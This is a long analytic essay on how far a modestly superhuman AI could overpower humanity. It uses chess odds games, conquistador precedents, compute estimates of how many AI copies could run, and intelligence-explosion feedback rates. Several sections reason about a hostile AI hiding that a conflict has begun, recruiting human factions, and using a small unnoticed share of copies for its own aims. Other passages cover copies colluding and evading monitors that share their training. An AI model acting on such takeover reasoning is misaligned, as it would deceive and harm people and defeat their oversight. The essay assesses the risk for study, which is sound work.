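A strong chess player can make a game against a weak one more even by starting with a piece missing, which is called giving odds. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used such games to find out how much extra material an ordinary player needs against a superhuman machine. titotal, who is rated about 1100, played Stockfish 14, a chess engine rated about 3549. Without odds, a player rated that far below an opponent has about one chance in 1.3 million of winning.

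With an extra queen, titotal won nine out of ten games against Stockfish by avoiding blunders and exchanging pieces whenever possible. Players conventionally count a queen as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one, so titotal started with 39 points to Stockfish's 30. Exchanging all the bishops and knights makes the count 27 to 18, which raises titotal's advantage from 30% to 50% and leaves Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with.

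With an advantage of two bishops, titotal won two games out of four. An extra rook helped much less. It took titotal about 20 games to get a draw and about 30 more to get a win. A rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, so Stockfish usually won back most of the missing material before the rook could matter.

titotal converted these win rates into equivalent ratings, meaning the rating of a player who would do as well against Stockfish without a handicap. For a win rate *p*, the Elo formula gives:

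equivalent rating = 3549 + 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*))

| Stockfish plays without | titotal's win rate | Published equivalent rating | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 2% | 2750 | 2873 |
| Two bishops | 50% | 3549 | 3549 |
| A queen | 90% | 3900 | 3931 |

The published rook figure is more than 100 points too low, because a player rated 2750 would win only about 1% of games against Stockfish. Counting titotal's draw as half a win would raise the figure further, to about 2945. The figure for two bishops is very uncertain, because two wins in four games are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 7% to 93%, or an equivalent rating from about 3100 to 4000.

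Taken at face value, the queen was worth about 2,800 rating points to titotal. That is hard to reconcile with the experience of grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes. Kaufman, rated about 2400, has roughly even games with students rated 1800 when he starts without a knight, so the knight is worth about 600 points to them. He thinks it is worth about 1,000 points to an international master (one rank below grandmaster), 200 to a player rated 900, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Young children lose so many pieces by accident that one more makes little difference.

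So extra resources help only as far as their owner knows how to use them. But if a knight is worth so little to weak players, a queen should not be worth 2,800 rating points to a casual one. The most likely explanation for this mismatch is that Stockfish is bad at playing with a handicap.

### Engines that play for human mistakes

Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply. This works very well in an equal game. But when Stockfish is a queen down, every move loses against the best replies, so it tends to choose the one that delays defeat the longest. It rejects risky moves that an amateur would probably answer wrongly.

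More computation can make a chess engine win less often when it starts with fewer pieces. In *Search-contempt* (2025), Joshi tested Leela, an open-source engine, in games it started without its queen. With ordinary search, Leela won 35% of games against a fixed opponent when it examined 800 positions per move, but only 25% when it examined 20,000. Kaufman explained in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that searching deeper "just convinces the engine that everything is hopeless".

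Joshi's solution is to have the engine briefly examine the opponent's possible replies, then freeze its estimate of how likely each one is, even if a deeper search shows that some are mistakes. The engine can then search deeper while still modeling an opponent who can make mistakes. With this change, Leela won 58% of games when it searched 800 positions per move and 82% when it searched 20,000.

Volunteers also trained versions of Leela specially for games with missing pieces. Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes training runs of 100,000 to 500,000 games, typically between Leela and networks that imitate human players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives results from before and after this training. In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara, playing with an extra knight, won six games, lost two and drew two against a version without this training.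 That December, Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating, won one game, lost six and drew seven against a trained version.

The trained engines went on to beat some of the best players in the world. Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, lost 14–2 in 2025 despite starting with an extra knight (McShane, *Man and machine*, 2025). This was a good result by human standards, according to *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025), because players in the world top 50 had previously scored only 4% against the same version, with no wins in 80 games. Nakamura later played with an extra rook and lost 9.5–4.5 (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, 2025).

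In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games when Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. Several grandmasters tried and failed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) lists one winner, the elite blitz player Jeffery Xiong, who won 20 to 14.

### How much of this is haste

Nearly all of those games were blitz, where each player has only a few minutes per game. People blunder far more when short of time, so blitz results exaggerate how well the engine would do against careful opponents.

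The best evidence from slow games comes from a tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025, where the human players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move and competed for prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela, playing without a rook, won 18 games, drew eight and lost five against opponents with an average rating of 2166. A player rated 2321 with a full set of pieces would be expected to do about as well. Leela had performed at 2909 in blitz with the same handicap, so the extra time was worth about 600 points to the humans. The project estimates that in slow games, a player rated about 2400 would be evenly matched with Leela when given a rook's advantage, and a player rated about 2600 when given a knight's.

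The online results have other biases. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* covers games in which Leela started without two or more pieces, up to a queen and two rooks. The author suspects that the statistics overstate Leela's strength because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder challenge, while people who keep losing play on. Humans also tend to copy Leela's fast pace, which makes them play worse. One reader added that people probably resign too early, since the games don't affect their ratings. The author guesses that these effects inflate Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points.

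Some handicaps are still too large for Leela to overcome. Another reader, who had played only about 15 normal games of chess, beat Leela within about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights.

titotal's general conclusion therefore survives: some disadvantages are too great for any amount of skill. The numbers do not survive. Kaufman, in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, estimates that a player with an extra queen needs a rating of about 2350 to break even with Leela in blitz. Subtracting 600 points for slow play gives 1750, still far above titotal's 1100. (The 600 points come from games with a different handicap and stronger players, so this is only a guess.) A machine that anticipates human mistakes needs much less material than one that expects perfect play. An AI that learned from an enormous record of human writing would probably be more like Leela than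 Stockfish in this respect.

### What the board leaves out

Unlike chess, where both players can see the whole board, real conflicts involve secrets, new technology, betrayal and a much wider choice of strategies, all of which titotal expects to favour the more intelligent side. But the imbalance in resources could also be far greater than a queen's advantage in chess. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might face the world's combined armed forces while still depending on humans for electricity and computers.

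Chess players also know when the game has started. An AI with hostile aims has no reason to tell people that a conflict has begun, and they can't use their extra resources in a conflict they don't know about. Nor are the two sides' resources clearly separated at the start, as they are in chess. Companies already give AI systems work to do and access to their computers, so by the time anyone recognised a conflict, the AI would already control some of people's resources.

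Finally, a captured chess piece never fights for the other side, but in war and politics people often change sides. The argument from conquest depends on the fact that a small force can become a large one by recruiting its opponent's subjects.

### Three conquests

Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that small forces have sometimes conquered large parts of the world with only a modest advantage. He was responding to the common assumption that an AI would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over.

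| Commander | Campaign | His own force | Opponents | Local help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | Mexico, 1519–1521 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon | The Aztec empire, with several million people | 80,000–200,000 warriors in the final assault |
| Francisco Pizarro | Peru, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | The Inca empire, which was larger still | Some Inca generals, then puppet rulers |
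| Afonso de Albuquerque | The Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 European soldiers | Several rich states, some with more cannon than he had | Allies gained from local conflicts |

Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese commander Albuquerque never defeated an empire's full strength in a single battle. Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a visitor, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When a larger Spanish force came to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The city then rose against him and he fled with heavy losses, but he returned the following year with a huge army of the Aztecs' enemies, chiefly from the city of Tlaxcala. Pizarro promised the Inca emperor a peaceful meeting and then ambushed him. Albuquerque concentrated on ports that controlled trade and left the inland empires in place.

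In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a way of persuading people to obey. A small force wins one fight, gains allies from it and uses them in the next. Cortés's side grew from about 500 to at least 80,000 in 25 months, doubling roughly every three months. He only needed to be strong enough for the next step, and never needed to be able to beat the whole empire with the men he had landed with.

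Kokotajlo credits the conquerors' success to somewhat better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. An AI with a comparable advantage might not need a miraculous weapon. It could advise one human faction in a conflict with others, and might be the real ruler by the end.

### Disease, allies and luck

Many readers objected that European diseases were the main reason the conquests succeeded. Kokotajlo at first responded by limiting the conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but removed the limit after reading three histories of the period. The order of events in Mexico gives some support for removing it, since Cortés had entered the capital and seized the emperor before smallpox spread there in 1520. Disease can also explain only so much, because an empire that had been a thousand times stronger than its invaders would still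 be a hundred times stronger after losing 90% of its strength. But an empire that loses its commanders and administrators may lose much more than 90% of its ability to act together.

The limit still seems worth keeping. Smallpox struck Mexico before Cortés's final assault, and Pizarro arrived in Peru during an epidemic and a civil war. Of the three, only Albuquerque succeeded without such a disaster, and he achieved the least, because he took ports rather than empires. His plan was also incomplete in 1513, contrary to Kokotajlo's account, since his attack on Aden failed that year and Portugal gained firm control of Hormuz only in 1515.

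Another difficulty is that the Spanish relied on native allies. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, about 1,000 Spaniards made up roughly 1% of their side. Commenters on Kokotajlo's talk cited Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* to argue that the local peoples were rivals who sought out allies for their own purposes. The Tlaxcalans could reasonably think they were using Cortés against an old enemy. The Spanish also left many local rulers in place and governed through them for years, so their early control was weaker than a map suggests.

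Kokotajlo counts the allies as part of his argument, because they are how a small force wins. The Spanish did end up in charge, and they later broke their treaties with the people who had fought for them. This is a good reply, but it makes the precedent more conditional. The Spanish took over a large conflict that was already likely to break out, and they might have failed against a united empire.

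Kokotajlo may have chosen only cases in which the conquerors won. He answers that three such conquerors from one small corner of Europe, within three decades, are too many for coincidence, and that he had predicted a third case before he found Albuquerque. When someone asked about failures, he estimated that about six to twelve expeditions in the Americas found little and then starved.

Other failures were more serious. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast, marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four reached Mexico. Spain never subdued the Mapuche of southern Chile. In Peru itself, a rebellion led by Manco Inca wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. The record supports Kokotajlo's claim that such conquests are "occasionally possible", but not much more.

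Support from home explains less of Cortés's success in Mexico than one might expect, because he was acting illegally and his own government tried to arrest him. Albuquerque received more help. But all three men brought their civilisation's ships, steel and guns, which they could not have made themselves. An AI would start with a civilisation's written knowledge and would still have to acquire physical resources.

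The conquerors were also no cleverer than the people they conquered. Their advantage was technology and experience. They had seen first contact before, while the Inca emperor had no way to learn what had happened in Mexico a decade earlier. An AI might have a similar advantage, because it could study thousands of human conflicts, while people have never fought one against an AI. But news now travels in hours, so a first attack that failed, or succeeded only locally, would warn everyone else.

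### What a modest lead can buy

The chess results give a rough estimate of how much material a small rating lead is worth. Assuming Leela at full strength is about as good as Stockfish, its break-even points in slow games imply that a missing knight offsets a lead of about 950 rating points and a missing rook about 1,150. By the guess above, a missing queen offsets about 1,800. Kaufman values a knight at about three pawns at the start of the game, so a pawn is worth about 300 points.

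| Stronger side plays without | Approximate cost in Elo points | Expected score with a 200-point lead | Expected score with a 2,000-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 76% | Over 99.9% |
| A pawn | 300 | 36% | Over 99.9% |
| A knight | 950 | 1.3% | 99.8% |
| A rook | 1,150 | 0.4% | 99.3% |
| A queen | 1,800 | 0.01% | 76% |

These figures are crude because ratings for engines and for people come from separate sets of games, and the disadvantage of missing a piece depends on who is playing. But the difference between the columns is too large for such errors to matter much. A 200-point lead can't make up for one missing pawn out of eight, while a 2,000-point lead can make up for a missing queen.

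The example system's lead in quality would therefore barely help it in an open fight against people who were united and knew what they were facing. Even the 2,000-point AI would be in trouble if the fight began on its first day. Its disadvantage in resources would be far greater than that of a chess engine playing without its queen, and closer to that of an engine with only a king, which cannot win.

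Whether an AI is slightly or far more capable than humans, it would have to acquire resources before people moved against it. Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs suggests how that might happen. He needed rulers who let him in and a large population that already hated the Aztecs. An AI with a modest lead would likewise need to find divided opponents, willing allies and slow reactions, while a far more capable one might be able to create those conditions itself.

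People can also change how much intelligence it takes to offset an advantage in resources. The knight in Kaufman's example is worth twenty times as much to a master as to a child. Similarly, humanity's resources would be worth more if governments had learned through practice to detect an attack early, agree on a response and cut off an AI's computers.

If a single copy of the example system began with one human helper and doubled its following as quickly as Cortés did, it would need nine doublings, or more than two years, just to reach the 500 men he landed with. It would need to recruit far fewer people if it could run a million copies of itself and have them serve as most of its followers.

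## Counting copies, speed and coordination

Cortés took two years to gather his army, but anyone who can run one copy of an AI program can run another as soon as a computer is free. The number of copies therefore depends mostly on how many computers are available, which people can estimate. This number matters because one slightly superhuman AI would be a weak opponent for a society, but a few hundred million of them might not be.

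### Karnofsky's calculation

Training a large AI model takes far more computing than running it. In the essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky used this difference to estimate how many copies a developer could run. Karnofsky assumed that the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run, which gives:

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time

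A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is about 317 million years of work. If training used the computers for a year, the same computers could afterwards run about 317 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number of copies as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more computers.

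Both inputs came from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated the computing needs of advanced AI partly by comparison with the human brain. Karnofsky assumed that running a copy would take a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, and that training would take ten times as much computation as Cotra expected to be available in 2036. An error in either input changes the number of copies by the same factor. If a copy needed ten times as much computing power to run, there would be 32 million copies.

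### The same calculation with current figures

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To compare their speed with people's, we need a rate for human thought in the same unit. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses 380 words a minute, or about eight tokens a second. *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, assumes ten. Other estimates go up to 13. The figures below use ten.

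Running a model takes about two operations per token for each active parameter (a number the model uses to produce that token). *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) estimates that the largest models of 2026 have about 1.3 trillion active parameters and took 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations to train. A copy working at human speed would then need 2.6 × 10¹³ operations per second.

| System | Operations to train | Operations per second for one human-speed copy | Copies for a year |
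|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Planned Obsolescence) | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10¹³ | 0.1 million |
| Largest 2026 models (Nesov) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 1.6 million |
| Largest 2028 models (Nesov's forecast) | 2 × 10²⁸ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 4 million |
| Largest 2031 models (Nesov's forecast) | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 7 million |
| Karnofsky's human-level system | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |

Nesov's figures are informed guesses, since the leading companies don't publish theirs. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists as known used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and Nesov's figure for 2026 is two to three times that. Even so, the number of copies comes out about 200 times smaller than Karnofsky's, and on this forecast it would still be far smaller in 2031.

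The reason is that larger models also take more computing to run. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and running takes about two per parameter for each token produced. The number of parameters cancels out, so the computing that trained a model can produce about three times as many tokens as the model read in training. Only more training text, or more passes over the same text, raises the number of copies. By this rule, Karnofsky's 317 million copies would need about 33 quadrillion tokens of training text, 200 times what Nesov's figures imply for 2026. Nesov expects developers to start running short of new text in 2027.

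Planned Obsolescence had expected a faster rise. It assumed that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each have ten times the parameters and training data of the model before, so that OpenAI could run tens of millions of copies of GPT-6. If each copy were as good as one of OpenAI's researchers, the company's research workforce would grow 100,000-fold. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI focused on the later stages of training instead, and GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's.

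### Counting chips

Developers have many more computers than one training run uses, so it makes more sense to count their chips. The usual unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.2 million. If all those chips were as efficient as Epoch assumes in its estimate of digital workers, they could run about 16 million copies of Nesov's 2026 model at human speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the worldwide stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, which could run about 140 million copies at that efficiency.

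The example system's million copies, running at ten times human speed, do as much thinking as ten million copies at human speed. On these figures, one leading company already had enough chips at the end of 2025 to run them all, but only if it used the chips for nothing else.

Counting tokens assumes that an AI's token does as much work as a person's, which is doubtful. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinks the equivalent of roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output would match that of about 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch's combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. This estimate covers only tasks that the AI could do.

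The number of copies also depends on how much text each one has to process. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens per second the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce running an open model with a trillion parameters. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens per second, enough for two billion copies working at human speed. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could produce only 500 million, enough for 50 million copies. Copies working on long projects would be closer to the second case.

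So a developer with the first human-level system could probably run between one million and a few tens of millions of copies. That is comparable to the workforce of a very large company, but Karnofsky's argument requires a population that rivals humanity's. The number of copies might grow quickly, though. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, the budget that ran 1.6 million copies would run about 270 million two years later. The 13-fold figure comes from tests in mathematics, science and games of skill, so costs may fall more slowly for ordinary work. Karnofsky's number still looks more plausible for a few years after the first human-level system than for its first day.

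### Thinking speed

The largest models write text several times faster than a person can think. Nesov assumes that developers design them to produce 60 to 80 tokens a second for each user, and Epoch assumes that users expect at least 35. These speeds are 3.5 to eight times a person's ten tokens a second, which is below the example system's tenfold advantage.

An AI that needs more tokens for the same task loses some of that advantage. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to a million tokens to do an hour of human work, which would take it between 28 minutes and four and a half hours at 60 tokens a second.

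Planned Obsolescence suggests that a developer could trade copies for speed, running ten million copies at human speed, one million at ten times human speed or 100,000 at a hundred times. Current hardware makes that trade hard. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, and one reading can serve hundreds of users. In Epoch's simplest model of a rack of 72 chips, serving one user instead of 869 generates that user's text only about 1.5 times faster. Different chips or smaller models can be much faster, but a company can't turn a million copies into a few extremely fast ones just by switching most of them off.

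Speed and numbers help with different parts of a job. Suppose that a project has *S* hours of steps that each depend on the one before, and *P* hours of work that splits up perfectly. With *n* copies working at *v* times human speed:

time = *S* / *v* + *P* / (*v* × *n*)

Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours at human speed, and 100 of those hours are steps that each depend on the one before. A million copies at human speed would finish it in about 100 hours, because they can divide the other 900 hours of work among themselves but must still do the dependent steps in order. One copy at ten times human speed would also take 100 hours, and a million copies at that speed would take about ten.

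Running more copies, or running them faster, does not shorten the wait for real-world processes. A cell culture takes just as long to grow however many copies are working on the project. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the same limit for products such as self-driving cars. Developers need time to test them in real conditions and find out how they fail, and the public may not want to take part. If the 1,000-hour project also included 500 hours of waiting for experiments, the million fast copies would need 510 hours.

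### Adding up a million copies

The example system also works all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so each copy works 4.2 times as many hours. At ten times human speed, one copy does the work of 42 people. If the copies' work adds up fully, a million copies do the work of 42 million people.

They probably don't add up fully. Some will repeat each other's work, wait for each other or spend time on coordination. A simple way to include this is to raise the number of copies, *N*, to a power λ between 0 and 1:

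output = 42 × *N*^λ

When λ is 1, doubling the copies doubles the output. When it is 0.5, output grows with the square root of the number of copies, so doubling them raises output by only about 41%.

| λ | Output, compared with one person working alone | Human workforce with the same output, if λ is the same for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 million | 42 million |
| 0.9 | 10.5 million | 64 million |
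| 0.7 | 670,000 | 210 million |
| 0.5 | 42,000 | 1.8 billion |

The output at the bottom of the table is a thousand times smaller than at the top, although the system is the same. Each 0.1 reduction in the exponent λ divides the output by about four. Anyone who says that a million copies would be overwhelming, or would mostly get in each other's way, is making an assumption about λ.

The last column matters because output is measured against one person working alone. An output of 42,000 is much more than a company of 42,000 people would achieve, since people also get in each other's way. If human output also grows with the square root of the number of workers, that company produces only about 205 times as much as one person, and it would take 1.8 billion people to match the million copies. A heavy penalty for parallel work therefore reduces what the copies can do, but it makes them stronger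 relative to a human workforce on the same project, because the penalty applies to their number and not to their speed.

That comparison assumes one project and the same λ on both sides, and either assumption could be wrong. Companies, markets and scientific fields exist partly to help large numbers of people work together, and copies might do worse without something similar. They might also do better, because they share the same training and can exchange long documents in seconds.

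Copies also achieve more in total when the goal splits into separate projects. If the million copies form 1,000 teams of 1,000, each on its own problem, the total at λ = 0.5 is 42 × 1,000 × √1,000, or about 1.3 million. This is 32 times the total when they all work on one problem. A hostile AI with many independent ways to gain power would therefore benefit more from its copies than one that needed a single difficult invention.

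### What is known about the exponent

Economists use the same exponent to describe research. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) raises the number of researchers to a power between 0 and 1, to allow for people duplicating each other's discoveries. The exponent is hard to measure because, over the past century, the number of researchers rose while the remaining problems probably became harder. Slow progress per researcher could come from duplication or from harder problems.

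Experiments with AI agents (models that use tools such as a browser to carry out tasks) show that the penalty depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with small teams in 180 configurations. Both had the same total number of tokens, so a team could not do better just by using more. On financial analysis, which splits into separate pieces, teams with a central coordinator did 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent.

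Teams also helped less as individual agents improved. Once a single agent succeeded on about 45% of tasks, adding more agents tended to help little or even make results worse. This is evidence against the idea that highly capable copies would gain the most from numbers. But the experiment held the total amount of thinking fixed, whereas a million copies would do a million times as much thinking as one. It also tested only small teams of 2025 models, so it is weak evidence about a million copies in 2027.

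One success by a much larger team would not be enough to determine the exponent either. Suppose 10,000 agents solve a hard problem in 100 hours. If their work added up fully, one agent would have needed a million hours, or about 114 years. If it grew with the square root of their number, they did the work of 100 agents, and one agent would have needed about 14 months. Researchers would have to give the same problem to a smaller team to tell which is closer.

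The simplest way to use extra copies is to have them all attempt the same problem, since this needs no coordination. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky, Ehrlich and colleagues (2024) let a model try to fix real software faults up to 250 times each. One attempt per fault fixed 15.9% of them, and 250 attempts fixed 56%. Automatic tests could check whether a fix was correct. When the researchers had to pick out the right answer without such a check, the benefit levelled off after a few hundred attempts.

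Those results also show how much copies share blind spots. After 250 attempts, 44% of the faults remained, because the model had almost no chance of fixing some faults however often it tried. If every attempt had had an independent 15.9% chance of fixing each fault, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them.

The same problem affects judgement. Suppose that *n* copies each estimate something, such as the chance that a plan will work, and that their errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their answers is then only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

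effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between their errors is just 0.01, a million copies are equivalent to about 100 independent judges, and another million would add almost nothing. People differ more in training and experience, so a crowd may notice a mistake that every copy makes. Copies with different instructions and sources of information would make less similar errors, but they would still share the same training.

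### Acting together against people

Karnofsky's argument holds only if the copies act together against people, as well as on tasks people give them. Nobody has seen AI systems act together against people on a large scale.

Copies of an AI system have the same training, so whatever leads one to misbehave may also lead the others to, including any copies set to watch them. Misbehaviour would be easier to contain if it were independent. If each of a million copies had an independent 2% chance of misbehaving, very close to 20,000 would misbehave, and people could set the other 980,000 to watch them. If copies can also pick up bad habits from each other, people can learn little about how a team will behave from testing one agent alone.

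Even widespread misbehaviour would not amount to a coordinated revolt, because copies can all cheat at their tasks in the same way without sharing an aim. A habit of cheating would also make it harder for copies to conspire. Conspirators have to rely on each other's work, and a copy that fakes its results for a human employer might fake them for other copies too.

Karnofsky thinks coordination would be fairly easy for AI systems, since they could communicate much as people do. Critics reply that whatever helps copies find and trust each other also helps people check them. If copies can recognise an ally from its messages, an investigator can read those messages or pretend to be an ally. Tools that let one AI verify another's intentions would also be what safety researchers want. The argument is weaker if copies don't need to communicate to coordinate, since identical systems in similar situations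 may make the same choice anyway.

### Who owns the computers and directs the work

AI copies need hardware to run on, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. According to Epoch AI, five large companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The number of copies therefore depends on how much hardware a few companies agree to supply, unlike the population Karnofsky imagines on another planet, which has its own land and food.

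Karnofsky accepts that people could switch off the servers and that this would make things harder for hostile AI, but he doubts that it would be enough against a very large population of AIs. Owning the servers is still a strong advantage if someone notices a problem in time and the companies can act quickly. They would also have to be willing to switch off millions of copies and lose all the useful work those copies do.

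The leading developers also don't control most of the hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. This makes it harder for one developer's AI to dominate by numbers, but a limit on those five companies would still leave plenty of chips for running copies elsewhere.

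Grace's main objection to arguments from numbers is that how much AI labour there will be and what it will be used for are empirical questions. AI systems that together are slightly more capable than John von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. The estimates above put the first human-level systems far from both extremes. Grace also describes a possible future in which most AI labour goes to tasks that people assign, leaving too little for a quick seizure of power. In that future, AI does most of the world's thinking only after several decades, and by then people have long experience with its attempts to gain power.

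Current market conditions give this scenario some support. Epoch's study of a compute crunch found that demand for AI-written text was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it was growing 3.4-fold. Most copies will therefore have paying customers who expect results. An AI company's million copies would be busy writing software or doing AI research, and a copy that neglected its job might be noticed.

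A small share of their time could still matter. Suppose that 1% of the example system's copies could work on their own aims without anyone noticing. If output grows in proportion to the number of copies, these 10,000 would do the work of 420,000 people. If it grows with the square root of that number, they would produce 4,200 times as much as one person, which is a tenth of what all million copies could produce on one project. The penalty for parallel work limits what a huge population can do, but it also narrows the gap in output between that population and a small hidden group.

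Critics of Karnofsky's scenario also doubt that anyone could put hundreds of millions of new workers to use within a year. A manager who received a million staff would have to decide what each should do and who should check it. New products need physical prototypes, trials and approval from regulators. Governments that saw a rival country close to human-level AI might take control of the project and use the copies for weapons and surveillance before science or business. That would hardly be reassuring, because it would put the copies closer to military power.

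Numbers and speed change the earlier verdict on a single copy of the example system. A million fast copies could outwork any existing company on tasks that divide well and whose results a computer can check, such as searching software for security flaws. They would have a much smaller advantage in work that depends on experiments, a long chain of decisions, or judgements that every copy would get wrong in the same way. Running them would take as many chips as running about ten million copies at human speed, and their advantage would last only as long as the owners of those chips kept the copies running.

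## Judging whether a small lead will stay small

The example system's lead in quality has stayed at 200 Elo points so far only by definition. A company with a million copies of such a system would probably put some of them on AI research. The small lead might last only months if those copies soon built a better system that then built a still better one, or years if they ran into obstacles.

I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky defended a version of this view in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, arguing that one AI project could go from modest ability to overwhelming superiority within weeks or even faster. Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small innovations in many organisations, which sell and copy each other's work, so a single project was unlikely to get far ahead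 of the rest. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that change would be more gradual. Before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at AI research, he reasoned, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse but still useful, so progress should start to accelerate earlier and more smoothly. This gradual change would still be fast. Christiano expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, while at recent growth rates a doubling takes more than twenty years.

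### How each improvement affects the next

The modern version of the argument depends on a number, *r*, which is how many times software capability doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Software capability means how much useful work AI can do on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling it is like having twice as many copies of the AI.

Each doubling of capability requires total research effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so the research needed for the next doubling is also 2^(1/*r*) times as much as for the last. But if AI does all the research, each doubling also makes the research go twice as fast. The length of each doubling, compared with the one before, is therefore:

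2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*)

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes six months | Ten doublings, if the first takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 years | 2 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3 years | 6 months |

When *r* is 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about nine times the time the first one takes. Nothing real can double forever, so the loop would run until it hit a limit that the formula leaves out.

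The starting speed matters as much as *r*. If the first doubling of capability takes a month, a loop with *r* at 0.8 completes ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, in two years, even though it keeps slowing down. A loop with *r* at 1.2 keeps speeding up, but needs three years to make the same gain if its first doubling takes six months.

Grace makes a similar objection to the argument from self-improvement: a feedback loop need not be fast. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without causing an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that most technologies arguably contribute to their own development in some way.

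### Estimating *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort has roughly tripled each year, since staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. To measure the software, researchers ask how much less computing it takes each year to train a model to a given level. If that efficiency also triples every year, then:

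*r* = ln(3) / ln(3) = 1

However, Cunningham and colleagues list widely varying published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency. Dividing the logarithm of each estimate by ln(3) gives a wide range for *r*.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
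| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 2.1 |

At the lowest of these values, each doubling would take more than three times as long as the last, and the loop would soon fade. At the highest, each doubling would take 30% less time than the last.

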